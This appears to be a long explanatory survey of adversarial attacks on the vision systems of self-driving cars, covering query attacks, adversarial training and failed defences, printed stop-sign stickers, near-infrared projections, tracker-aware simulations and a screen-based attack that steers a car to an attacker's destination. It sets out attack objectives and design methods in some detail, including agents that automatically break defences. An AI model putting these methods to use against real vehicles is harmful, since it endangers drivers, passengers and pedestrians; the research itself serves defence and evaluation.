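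Query attacks skip the substitute. If the target returns scores, the attacker can raise one pixel value slightly, lower it slightly and compare the results:

gradient for pixel i ≈ [L(x + h·uᵢ) − L(x − h·uᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small number and uᵢ changes only pixel i. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a full gradient takes 301,056 queries. Later methods need far fewer because they change many pixels at once. Square Attack, for instance, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

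A large number of queries can expose the attacker. A developer can also distort the scores without changing the top answer, so that comparing them misleads the attacker. But *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that query attacks adapted to this defense defeat even its best recent versions. A car also gives an attacker less information, since the driver sees at most a symbol on the dashboard, not the scores.

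### Training on adversarial images

The most successful defence is adversarial training. It combines the attacker's problem with the developer's:

min over Θ of Σ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ e of L(F(x + δ; Θ), z) ]

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. The first finds the most damaging change to each training image for the network's current weights. The second adjusts the weights so that the network labels the changed images correctly. The steps repeat because new weights have new weaknesses. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Madry and colleagues formalised the method with PGD as the attack in the first step, and their limit of 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 became standard.

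PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so adversarial training with it doesn't guarantee robustness. It is also slow, because every update requires an attack first. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

### Defences that failed

Many defences that needed less computation looked just as good when their inventors tested them. Some used a second classifier to detect and reject adversarial images, and others tried to clean each image before classifying it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how other researchers defeated such defences by designing attacks specifically for them. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and broke seven, which had only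 hidden the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen more. In all, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

Hiding the gradient is easy to do by accident. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. A slight change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the calculated gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The defence scores well, although the network behind it is as fragile as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient and include it when testing the altered image. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise.

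Defences against altered images can still fail when the attacker knows about them. In November 2026, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reported tests in which an AI agent had to use 60 web pages containing altered images. With JPEG compression as the defence, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. With random noise as the defence, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

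Researchers concluded that a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and can change strategy in response, as *TriShieldRAG* (2026) puts it. But adapting an attack takes skill and time, and two research groups may do it differently. *AutoAttack* therefore provides a fixed minimum test. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack. Its inventors tested more than 50 defended models and often found robustness over ten percentage points lower than claimed.

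RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to measure *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It accepts only types of model for which a standard test should be reliable, and it invites adapted attacks as a further check. An adapted attack lowered one CIFAR-10 model's score from 75.28%, the highest AutoAttack figure in the table, to 73.10%, which put the model in second place. Three published defences near the bottom of the table have robust accuracy below 0.3%.

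AutoAttack can still overstate how well a defence works. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), a filter raised robust accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points under the standard version of AutoAttack, but by only 2 to 6 under a version that averages over random draws.

Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower. A certificate like those from randomised smoothing gives a lower limit. For one small network on the leaderboard, a proof covers 32.24% of the test images and AutoAttack leaves 32.64% correct. The two limits are close, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

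Software may soon do much of the work of adapting attacks to defences. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, AI agents broke 37% of defences in their original research code and 87% of versions simplified for teaching. Current agents can probably do better than these 2025 results.

### How robust the best models are

Robustness has improved a great deal since the first adversarially trained models, but robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was lower by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. These averages use an alteration limit of 8 levels for the two CIFAR collections and 4 for ImageNet.

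Some of the strongest results are not on the leaderboard. In 2025 Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers on a mixture of real and computer-generated pictures (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. The table compares these models with those on the leaderboards and with the best undefended models in Bunzel's data. All figures are percentages.

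| Test | Best undefended model, clean accuracy | Robust model | Its clean accuracy | Its robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 99.5 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| | | Leaderboard's best | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| | | Wu and colleagues | 95.8 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 96.1 | Leaderboard's best | 75.2 | 42.7 |
| | | Wu and colleagues | 82.5 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 91.0 | Leaderboard's best | 78.8 | 62.1 |
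| | | Wang, Li and colleagues | 83.9 | 71.0 |

An undefended network with 94.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of zero. The leaderboard's ImageNet figure may be slightly too high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone, and adapted attacks lowered the same technique's score by 2 to 3 points on the smaller collections.

Larger models and more data have narrowed the gap between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 43 percentage points in 2018 to 21. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reduced it from 19 points for the previous best model to 13. Increasing model size alone helped little. Under a PGD test, replacing a small transformer with a much larger one raised robust accuracy only from 52.5% to 54.9% when both were trained on ImageNet. With a billion extra images and longer training, the larger one reached 68.2%.

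Progress seems to have slowed since then. In July 2026 Bunzel noted that the newest model on the leaderboards dated from 2024. The best CIFAR-10 result has risen by little more than a point since that year. Wu and colleagues gained their last few points with a larger network and five times as much training. Results on CIFAR-100 have improved least, and even the best model there fails on more than half of the attacked images.

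Robust pretraining also makes vision-language models harder to fool, but it lowers their scores on unaltered images. In one test in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), a model with an ordinary image network scored 75.7 on unaltered images and 34.8 when each pixel value could change by up to 4 levels. With a large, adversarially trained image network, it scored 68.0 and 52.1.

Protection against one kind of change carries over only partly to others. The billion-parameter network was trained only against changes that were limited at each pixel. It still had 70.4% robust accuracy when the limit was an L2 length of 2, but 46.7% when the limit was on the sum of all the changes. A visible sticker changes an image far more than either limit allows. Robust accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how a model copes with a noisy camera. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) found that a successful adversarial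 attack indicates weakness to noise-like changes only under some conditions.

### Access to the pixels

In all these experiments, the attacker edits the exact numbers the model receives. To do this in a car, an attacker would have to change the data between the camera and the software. Chernikova and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over one or more of the car's electronic control units, the small computers that run functions such as the engine and brakes. Some of these units communicate with the outside world, for example to receive updates. The network that connects them, the CAN bus, does not check who sent a message, so a compromised unit could pose as the camera.

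That scenario has practical problems. A classic CAN bus carries about one megabit per second, far too little for raw video, so the attacker would probably have to tamper with the camera's own connection or the computer that receives its images. The attack was also slow, taking about 5 seconds per image on one steering network and 25 on the other, while a camera may deliver 30 images a second. Faster hardware and one-step attacks would reduce the delay, but one-step attacks are weaker.

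An intruder with this much access might also be able to send false commands straight to the steering or brakes. Chernikova and colleagues answer that subtly altered images would be harder to notice, both for a person looking at the camera picture and for software that monitors the car for intrusions. This risk is a reason to protect the camera's connection, but it comes only from attackers who have already broken into the car. Other attackers have to change something in front of the lens. They can make changes much larger than 8 brightness levels, but they don't control the exact pixels that the model receives.

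## Experiments with printed signs, stickers and projected light

Stickers on a road sign, or light shone at it, have to fool a classifier or detector in pictures that the attacker never sees.

### Why patterns fail outside the file

Designers of adversarial image files tune a pattern to exact pixel values, but printing the pattern on a sign and photographing it changes those values. As the sign gets smaller in the picture, each pixel averages a larger area of its surface, so a fine pattern of light and dark dots blurs into grey. An oblique angle squeezes the pattern in one direction. Sun and shade change its brightness, printers can't reproduce every colour, and the camera adds noise and automatically adjusts exposure and colour balance.

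Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, measured how distance affects adversarial attacks. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs to fool the detector YOLO, printed them and photographed the prints. With the method that worked best at close range, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs from half a metre away, compared with 65% of unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. The attack no longer had any clear effect at that distance, but the detector was also missing most ordinary signs.

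A coarser pattern, designed to fool a classifier, worked better from 1.5 metres than from half a metre, so distance does not always weaken a pattern. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best over a limited range of distances, and that a vision system in a moving car would therefore identify the sign correctly in most frames.

### Optimising over many views

The patterns in that experiment were designed for a single view. In *expectation over transformation*, a method from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, the attacker instead looks for one pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

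maximise the average over v of [log P(t | v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x))]

Here x is the object's original colouring, x′ is the altered colouring, and v is a randomly chosen view with its own distance, angle, lighting and camera noise. P is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen answer t, d measures how different the two colourings look in that view, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised.

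The program picks a batch of random views and renders the object in each. It then calculates how the colour of every point on the surface should change to raise the average, adjusts the colours slightly and picks new views. This works because each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of the colours of points on the surface, so the program can trace the gradient back from the picture to the object.

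The logarithm favours patterns that work reasonably well everywhere. Suppose one pattern gives the target a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.6 from both. The average logarithms are about −2.3 and −0.5, so the program chooses the second pattern.

Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a model turtle so that a standard image classifier would label it "rifle", then 3D-printed it. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2. It also labelled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier labelled the same objects correctly when they had their normal colouring.

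The result showed that changes of viewpoint alone do not protect a classifier. It also showed that a pattern generally has to be more visible to work over a wider range of views. The attackers had full access to the classifier, and each photograph showed a single object rather than a street.

### The stop sign study

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) applied a similar idea to real road signs. The study is probably the best-known experiment on fooling self-driving cars, although it did not test a self-driving car.

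They looked for a change δ to a stop sign that would minimise

λ‖M·δ‖ + N + average over i of L(F(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ); Θ), t)

The last term is the classifier's loss for the wrong answer t, averaged over many images xᵢ of the sign. Some were real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, which the team included because simulation can miss physical effects. Others had simulated changes. Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in each image. N is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, and the first term keeps the change to the sign small.

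The mask M has ones where the pattern may appear and zeros elsewhere. It keeps the pattern on the sign, since an attacker can't control the background, and it can shape the stickers like ordinary graffiti. To choose the mask, the researchers first ran the optimisation over the whole sign with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. This showed which areas affected the classifier most, and they then repeated the optimisation with the pattern confined to those areas.

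Eykholt and colleagues built both of the classifiers they attacked and knew all their weights. The first distinguished 17 types of US sign and was 91% accurate. The second used German signs, with US stop signs in place of the German stop signs, and was 95.7% accurate. The attacks were meant to make the first classifier output "Speed Limit 45" and the second "Speed Limit 80".

In the stationary tests, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. An attempt counted as a success only if the classifier gave the target answer and correctly classified an unaltered sign from the same position. For the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a smartphone on a car that approached from about 75 metres at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame.

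| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster resembling a faded sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs with US stop signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed five times, each time with the camera within about 3 metres of the sign. The method also worked on other objects. An altered right-turn sign was classified as a stop sign from 11 of the 15 positions, and a sticker made a general image classifier label a microwave oven "phone" in 90% of photographs.

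The main weakness is that the researchers cropped the sign out of every picture by hand before classifying it. They later repeated the abstract-sticker test with partly random crops that still contained most of the sign. The two classifiers then gave the target answer in 70% and 60% of cases, and a wrong answer of any kind in 90% and 100%. Imprecise cropping made the target answer less likely, but it did not help the classifiers read the sign correctly.

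### The dispute over detectors

A car's software has to find a sign before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) therefore tested two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why an attack that fools a classifier might not fool a detector. Cropping a sign closely and resizing it removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the pattern shifts within the box from frame to frame. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which may be easier to disrupt, and they received none of the surrounding scene. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had shown a physical object fooling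 a detector, not that it was impossible.

Two months later, the same group fooled detectors with patterns optimised over frames from 12 videos of stop signs (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). All three patterns worked when edited into video, but only the most extreme one clearly worked in print. Faster R-CNN detected that sign in 16% of frames from medium and long distances, compared with 65% for an ordinary, smaller sign beside it. At close range the figures were 81% and 91%, so the detector usually found the altered sign eventually. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed, even in edited video.

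*Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reported in the same month that stickers could in fact fool YOLO. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gave the full method. The version of YOLO used in the attack considers 1,805 candidate boxes in each image. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to push its probability below the detection threshold in every box. The attack program therefore minimises the largest of these probabilities, averaged over views in which the sign appears at random positions and angles.

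The researchers also replaced the penalty on the size of the change with one on differences between neighbouring pixels:

Σ |δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ| + |δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − δᵢ,ⱼ|

where i and j number the rows and columns. This produces smooth patterns, which survive better when the sign is far away. It is the opposite of the checkerboard trigger used in poisoning, which makes these differences as large as possible.

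They designed the patterns to fool YOLO, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the patterns fooled it too. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the stop sign.

| Change and setting | YOLO | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

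The videos began about 9 metres from the sign. A car at 50 km/h can't stop in that distance even with hard braking, so its detector would need to find the sign from farther away than these tests covered. In a preliminary test of an appearing attack, printed stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO report stop signs that weren't there in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) tested printed stop signs over a longer drive towards the sign. They optimised the signs' patterns over many views to fool Faster R-CNN, averaging the loss over all the boxes it proposed, and left the word "STOP" unaltered so that people could still read it. They drove towards the signs in a car park from about 60 metres away, at 8 to 24 km/h, with an ordinary stop sign alongside for comparison.

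The detector found the ordinary sign in every frame. The first altered sign was designed to be detected as a person. The detector recognised it as a stop sign in only one of 405 frames, reported a person in 190 and reported nothing in the other 214. It did not recognise the other two altered signs in any of their 445 and 367 frames. This is a much stronger answer to Lu and colleagues' objection than the 2018 classifier results, because nobody cropped the images and the pattern worked during nearly the whole approach.

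### What remains of the objection

These experiments refute the prediction that camera movement alone would defeat such attacks. They support Lu and colleagues' narrower point that an attack's success rate against a classifier shows little about how well it would work against a detector. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) still reported a widespread belief that detectors were much harder to fool than classifiers.

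The largest remaining problem for an attacker is transfer, meaning whether a sign made to fool one detector also fools others. Chen and colleagues also tested seven other detectors on their indoor photographs. With the sign designed to cause any error, six detectors found the stop sign in all 15 photographs and the seventh found it in 12. The "person" sign transferred better, since three of the seven found a stop sign in four photographs or fewer. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses could not rely on either sign.

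The other problem is that the patterns work less well when they are made harder to notice. When Chen and colleagues used less conspicuous versions of their three patterns, the share of indoor photographs in which the detector missed the stop sign fell from 73–93% to 13–53%. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) points out that traffic signs have plain, uniform designs, so large changes to them are easy to notice. The stickers in the stop sign study were meant to be noticed but dismissed as graffiti.

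*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that the stop sign attack takes far more effort and expertise than covering the sign or knocking it over. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, since the wind can blow one down. This is a good argument against treating stickers as a wholly new danger. It is less convincing if the attacker wants to go unnoticed, because people tend to report a missing sign, but human drivers would keep stopping at one with graffiti on it. It also applies only to attacks that hide a sign, not to ones that make a car detect a sign where there is none.

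### Signs disguised as advertisements

An appearing attack makes a detector report a traffic sign where there is none, so the attacker doesn't have to touch a real sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to people but that a detector identifies as traffic signs. A false stop sign of this kind could make a car brake for no reason.

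Older methods adjusted individual pixels, which left conspicuous noise and tended to work only on the model used to design the attack. With an image generator, the attacker can search natural-looking pictures for one that the detector classifies as a sign. Without constraints, however, the generator may draw an actual stop sign, which defeats the purpose. In a user study, 68% of participants recognised the pictures from one earlier generator-based method as the signs they imitated.

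The new method, DiffSign, deals with this by steering the generator away from recognisable features such as the word "STOP". It also crops each picture to the main object so that the optimisation isn't spent on the background. The attacker can specify a style with a reference picture or a description, which matters for signs that the generator has rarely drawn. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 82.2% of the time with a stop sign, which the generator had learned well, but only 14.6% of the time with a Chinese speed limit sign when the method relied on what the generator had already learned.

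In physical tests at various distances, angles and lighting conditions, DiffSign succeeded 83.3% of the time on average, 3.6 times the rate of the earlier generator-based method and 4.9 times that of a pixel-based one. Ma and colleagues designed the pictures with full knowledge of a detector, then found that they transferred well across seven sign recognition models and also to two production cars. Poor transfer was the main weakness of the 2018 patterns, so this is probably the most important advance in printed attacks since then.

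### A patch on a small car's camera

Some newer patterns are less effective. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used an older type of image generator to make patches, starting from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. They put the patches on a stop sign in front of a small research car, whose onboard computer ran a compact version of the detector YOLOv5. They had trained the detector on images adapted to the car's camera, and the car and the sign stayed still during the tests.

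From 0.3 metres, the detector's average confidence in an unaltered stop sign was 0.78, and the largest patches lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36. From 0.9 metres, it was 0.90, and the same patches lowered it by only about 0.01. These figures are average confidence scores rather than counts of missed signs, so the detector may still have reported the sign in many of the frames.

The team also tried plain white and black squares of the same sizes. From 0.3 metres, these lowered confidence by 0.27 and 0.23, most of the drop caused by the designed patches. From 0.6 metres, the large black square had a larger effect than any of the three patches. Much of the damage may therefore come from covering part of the sign. In a similar check in the BadNets experiments, a yellow square reduced the accuracy of an unpoisoned network.

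The 2018 stop sign study compared its stickers with a clean sign but not with plain stickers, so it did not test whether simply covering part of the sign would cause the same errors. That is unlikely, because a plain sticker would rarely make a classifier label the sign "Speed Limit 45" in particular. Covering is a more plausible explanation for the success of hiding attacks, in which any loss of confidence helps the attacker.

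### Light that people can't see

Light can change how a sign looks without leaving anything on it. The 2022 survey describes an early method, SLAP, that briefly projects a visible pattern onto the sign. Gupta and Passerone describe several others. In one experiment, reflected sunlight made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, and another experiment used shadows. GhostStripe uses lights that flicker too fast for people to notice. Most cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker appears as coloured stripes across the sign. Another team designed patches that show up only when a car's headlights shine on them at night.

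Camera sensors also respond to *near-infrared* light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. A filter can block it, but Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues report in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that modern cars often lack one. Earlier infrared attacks on signs used lasers, and the attacker usually could not choose which error they caused. The new method, presented at a security conference in February 2026, projects a pattern without a laser and lets the attacker aim for a particular wrong answer.

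Infrared light mostly affects the red values in the camera's image, so an attacker has fewer colours to work with than when using a sticker. Zimmer and colleagues modelled this shift for different levels of daylight and built the pattern from coarse blocks, because a projection can't reproduce single pixels. They optimised it to work across changes in brightness, alignment and viewpoint, as Athalye and colleagues had done for the turtle. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier's weights, but needs the probabilities it assigns to altered images. The researchers suggest that an attacker might get these through a car's debugging interface.

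Success rates reached 100% under some conditions, including tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. These are the best results, not averages. The infrared light has less effect in stronger daylight because the lamp's power stays the same. The researchers notified Tesla, Mercedes and the camera system maker Mobileye, among others.

#### A rotating display

Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, put a spinning display with infrared lights in front of the sign. A camera with a long enough exposure blends the moving lights into a solid shape, which the attacker can change or switch off remotely. For the camera to capture the whole shape, the exposure has to last for at least one rotation:

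exposure time ≥ 1 / rotations per second

At 30 rotations a second, the exposure would have to last at least a thirtieth of a second. Cameras use much shorter exposures in bright daylight, so the attack is limited to dim conditions and night.

The researchers simulated the display on pictures of a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign, then filmed real signs from 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres with a camera that had no infrared filter. They tested 12 models and reported the most detailed results for two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt. The success rate was the share of frames in a 30-second video to which the classifier gave any wrong label.

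In the main daytime tests, held indoors, ResNet-50 misread the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. The 30 km/h sign was harder to attack at close range. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt misread it in only 2% to 17% of frames from 5 metres, depending on the shape displayed, but in 41% to 100% from 10 metres or more. One shape made ConvNeXt misread the stop sign in at least 97% of daytime frames from 15 and 20 metres. At night, it did so in only 0.2% of frames from 15 metres and 7.3% from 20 metres, because the camera no longer captured the shape accurately. With the lights off, both classifiers read the signs correctly in nearly every frame.

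The most common wrong answer was "no vehicles", whichever sign was behind the display. The attacker could therefore cause an error but had little control over which one. Kühr and colleagues did not use a vehicle, and the camera stayed still in each video.

Kühr and colleagues note that an attack that fails at close range still leaves a car little time to react, because the car reads the sign correctly only in the last few metres. At 50 km/h, a car 10 metres away reaches the sign in 0.7 seconds. The patches on the small research car, by contrast, worked at close range but became less effective with distance. Such an attack would give a car more time to recognise the sign before the patches took effect, and the tracking software might then keep the sign in memory.

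#### Filters

Kühr and colleagues propose defending against infrared attacks with a filter in front of the camera sensor. Zimmer and colleagues point out that a filter would add to the cost of every camera and remove infrared light that helps cars detect lane markings. They also tried covering the sign with an infrared-absorbing film, but it made the sign considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light. They instead propose software to detect the infrared pattern in the image. It scored up to 99% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

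### Visibility and equipment

The less people can see of an attack, the more it tends to depend on the camera and the conditions.

| Attack | What people can see | What the attacker needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered poster or stickers | A sign that looks faded or vandalised | A printer, access to the sign and a model to design on | Often transfers poorly to other detectors |
| DiffSign | A picture resembling a logo or street art | A printer, an image generator and a model to design on | The picture must be in the camera's view and keep its effect on an unknown model |
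| Visible projection | A pattern of light on the sign | A projector with a clear view of the sign | The light is conspicuous |
| Near-infrared projection | Nothing on the sign | Inexpensive lighting equipment and the classifier's scores | Fails if the camera has an infrared filter; weaker in strong daylight |
| Near-infrared display | A spinning device that is hard to see through its motion | Custom-built electronics at the sign | Fails if the camera has a filter; doesn't work in bright daylight |

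*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposed an attack that places a nearly transparent sticker with small dots on the camera lens instead of altering the sign. The sticker affects every object of the chosen kind that the camera records, but the attacker needs physical access to the car.

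## Simulations and small-vehicle tests of complete driving systems

Most studies of printed signs and projected light count the frames that a model misreads. Whether those errors lead to a wrong manoeuvre depends on the tracker, the planner, the brakes and how far away the car is at the time.

In an *open-loop* test, a model processes recorded images, and its outputs don't affect the next image. In a *closed-loop* test, the outputs control a real or simulated car, whose movement changes what the camera records next. Suppose a pattern on the road makes a model steer slightly left. In an open-loop test, the next frame still shows the road from the middle of the lane, but in a closed-loop test it shows the road from further left, and the system may then correct the error or make it worse.

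### When a hidden stop sign leads to a violation

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier studies of attacks that hide road objects had reported only missed detections, so they tested whether such attacks could make a simulated car run a stop sign. They chose the most effective published attack on each of four detectors, including Eykholt and colleagues' 2018 attack on YOLO, and printed the altered signs at full size.

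The team used a phone to film each sign beside a real road, from 45 metres away down to 4, and measured how often the detector found it in each of nine distance ranges. They then used these rates in a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the program randomly deleted 60% of the simulated car's detections at that distance. The car had a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo project and speed control from OpenPilot, an open driver-assistance system.

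At 40, 48 and 56 km/h, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in settings where it stopped reliably for an ordinary sign, even though the detectors missed the altered signs about 45% of the time on average.

Tracking explains most of this. A tracker typically drops an object only after the detector has missed it in several frames in a row. If the chance of a miss is p in each frame and the frames are independent, the chance of R misses in a row is

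pᴿ

Apollo sets R to 6. The chance of six misses in a row is about 5% if p is 0.6, and 89% if p is 0.98. In one attack on the detector YOLOv3, p was only 0.096 between 15 and 20 metres, just before the car had to start braking from 48 km/h, so the chance of six misses in a row was less than one in a million.

The average success rates also made the attacks look stronger than they were. The attack on YOLOv2, an older detector, had the highest rate, 71%. But YOLOv2 never detected even an ordinary sign from more than 20 metres away, so an ordinary sign with no attack on it would have scored 66% by the same measure.

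#### Designing for a moving car

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacker designs the pattern. Earlier methods gave equal weight to all sizes at which the sign might appear in the image, but a camera in a moving car records some sizes far more often than others. A sign of width L at distance D has a size in the image of

s = fL / D

where f is the camera's focal length. If the car moves at a constant speed v and the camera takes η frames per second, the number of frames at each size is proportional to

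ηfL / (v s²)

Small images of the sign are therefore the most common. The camera takes as many frames between 40 and 30 metres from the sign as between 20 and 10, but the sign's size in the image changes six times as much over the second stretch. The new method weights each size s by 1/s².

The attacker also optimises the pattern only for distances at which hiding the sign can affect whether the car stops. Hiding it has no effect farther away, where the detector can't find it anyway, or closer in, where the car no longer has room to stop.

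The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign, with ten runs for each setting.

| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Attack designed for a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 40 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 40 km/h | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 48 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 40 km/h | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 48 km/h | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 56 km/h | 0% | 100% |

Higher speed helps the attacker because the car has to start braking further from the sign. At 56 km/h the car needed about 20 metres to stop, and the new pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 40 km/h the car could brake later, and between 10 and 15 metres the pattern hid the sign in only 4% of frames. The 10% in the table came from a smoother version of the pattern.

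The older attacks' complete failure depended partly on the settings. When the team varied the tracker and the braking strength at 56 km/h, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 18% of runs on average, compared with 98% for the new attack. The original attack succeeded only when the car braked gently. Pedestrians were also easier to hide than stop signs. An earlier pattern, printed on a T-shirt, led to simulated collisions in 47% of runs in its original form and 82% after a redesign.

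The simulation may have made tracking look more protective than it is. It deleted detections independently, but real misses probably cluster because successive frames look alike, and a tracker drops an object after a run of misses. A tracker's memory can also help an attacker who wants the car to react to an object that isn't there. With one of the study's settings, the tracker accepts an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after 40 misses. At 20 frames a second, a false object would last for two seconds after the detector stopped reporting it.

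### Patterns that steer a car

Attacking lane keeping may be a more direct way to cause a wrong manoeuvre, because the system adjusts the steering continually. At 100 km/h, a heading error of one degree moves the car sideways by about half a metre every second. If the car has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, it will cross the lane marking in less than two seconds unless something corrects the error.

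In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Sato and colleagues misled a lane-centring system with patterns that look like dirt on the road. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caused sustained steering errors and safety violations. Its own attack is instead meant to keep the car driving normally but take it to a place the attacker chooses, for example to rob a passenger or steal cargo.

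The attacker's vehicle drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim's car and has a screen on its rear. Before the attack, a program designs five pictures, each meant to make the victim's car steer at a particular angle: 18 or 6 degrees to the left or right, or straight ahead. The program looks for changes in the background and navigation signals that make a picture fail, then adjusts the picture to work despite them.

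During the drive, a camera facing backwards tracks the victim's car. If l is the car's sideways distance from the attacker's route and θ is its heading error, the attacker calculates a steering correction of

−k₁l − k₂θ

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed constants. The screen then shows the picture whose angle is closest to this correction. The attacker knows the driving model's weights but does not receive its live outputs or its planned route.

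Sun and colleagues tested the attack in CARLA on two driving models, SimLingo (a vision-language model) and TCP (a smaller conventional network). With each model, the victim's car reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Counting both models together, the attack succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction and 20 of 26 with three.

Feedback seems to be the attack's main strength. After a change of picture, the car's steering moved in the intended direction only 73% of the time with SimLingo and about 78% with TCP, but the attacker could correct the error by showing another picture, which isn't possible with a fixed sticker. The study does not report a simulated run with a blank screen, so part of the attack's success may come from the models' tendency to follow the car ahead.

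The hijacked cars mostly drove normally. They ran none of the seven red lights in one comparison, but failed to make the required second stop at two of five stop signs. On one route, the attack worked fully in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Heavy rain interfered with it by blurring the picture, and a reflection at sunset did so by changing the picture's colours.

A defence called *local gradient smoothing*, which blurs parts of the image that have unusually sharp contrasts, reduced the number of successful hijacks from 13 to 9 on 14 one-junction routes. In the four additional attacks that failed, the car still covered 98% to 99% of the attacker's route, so a passenger would have ended up in the wrong place.

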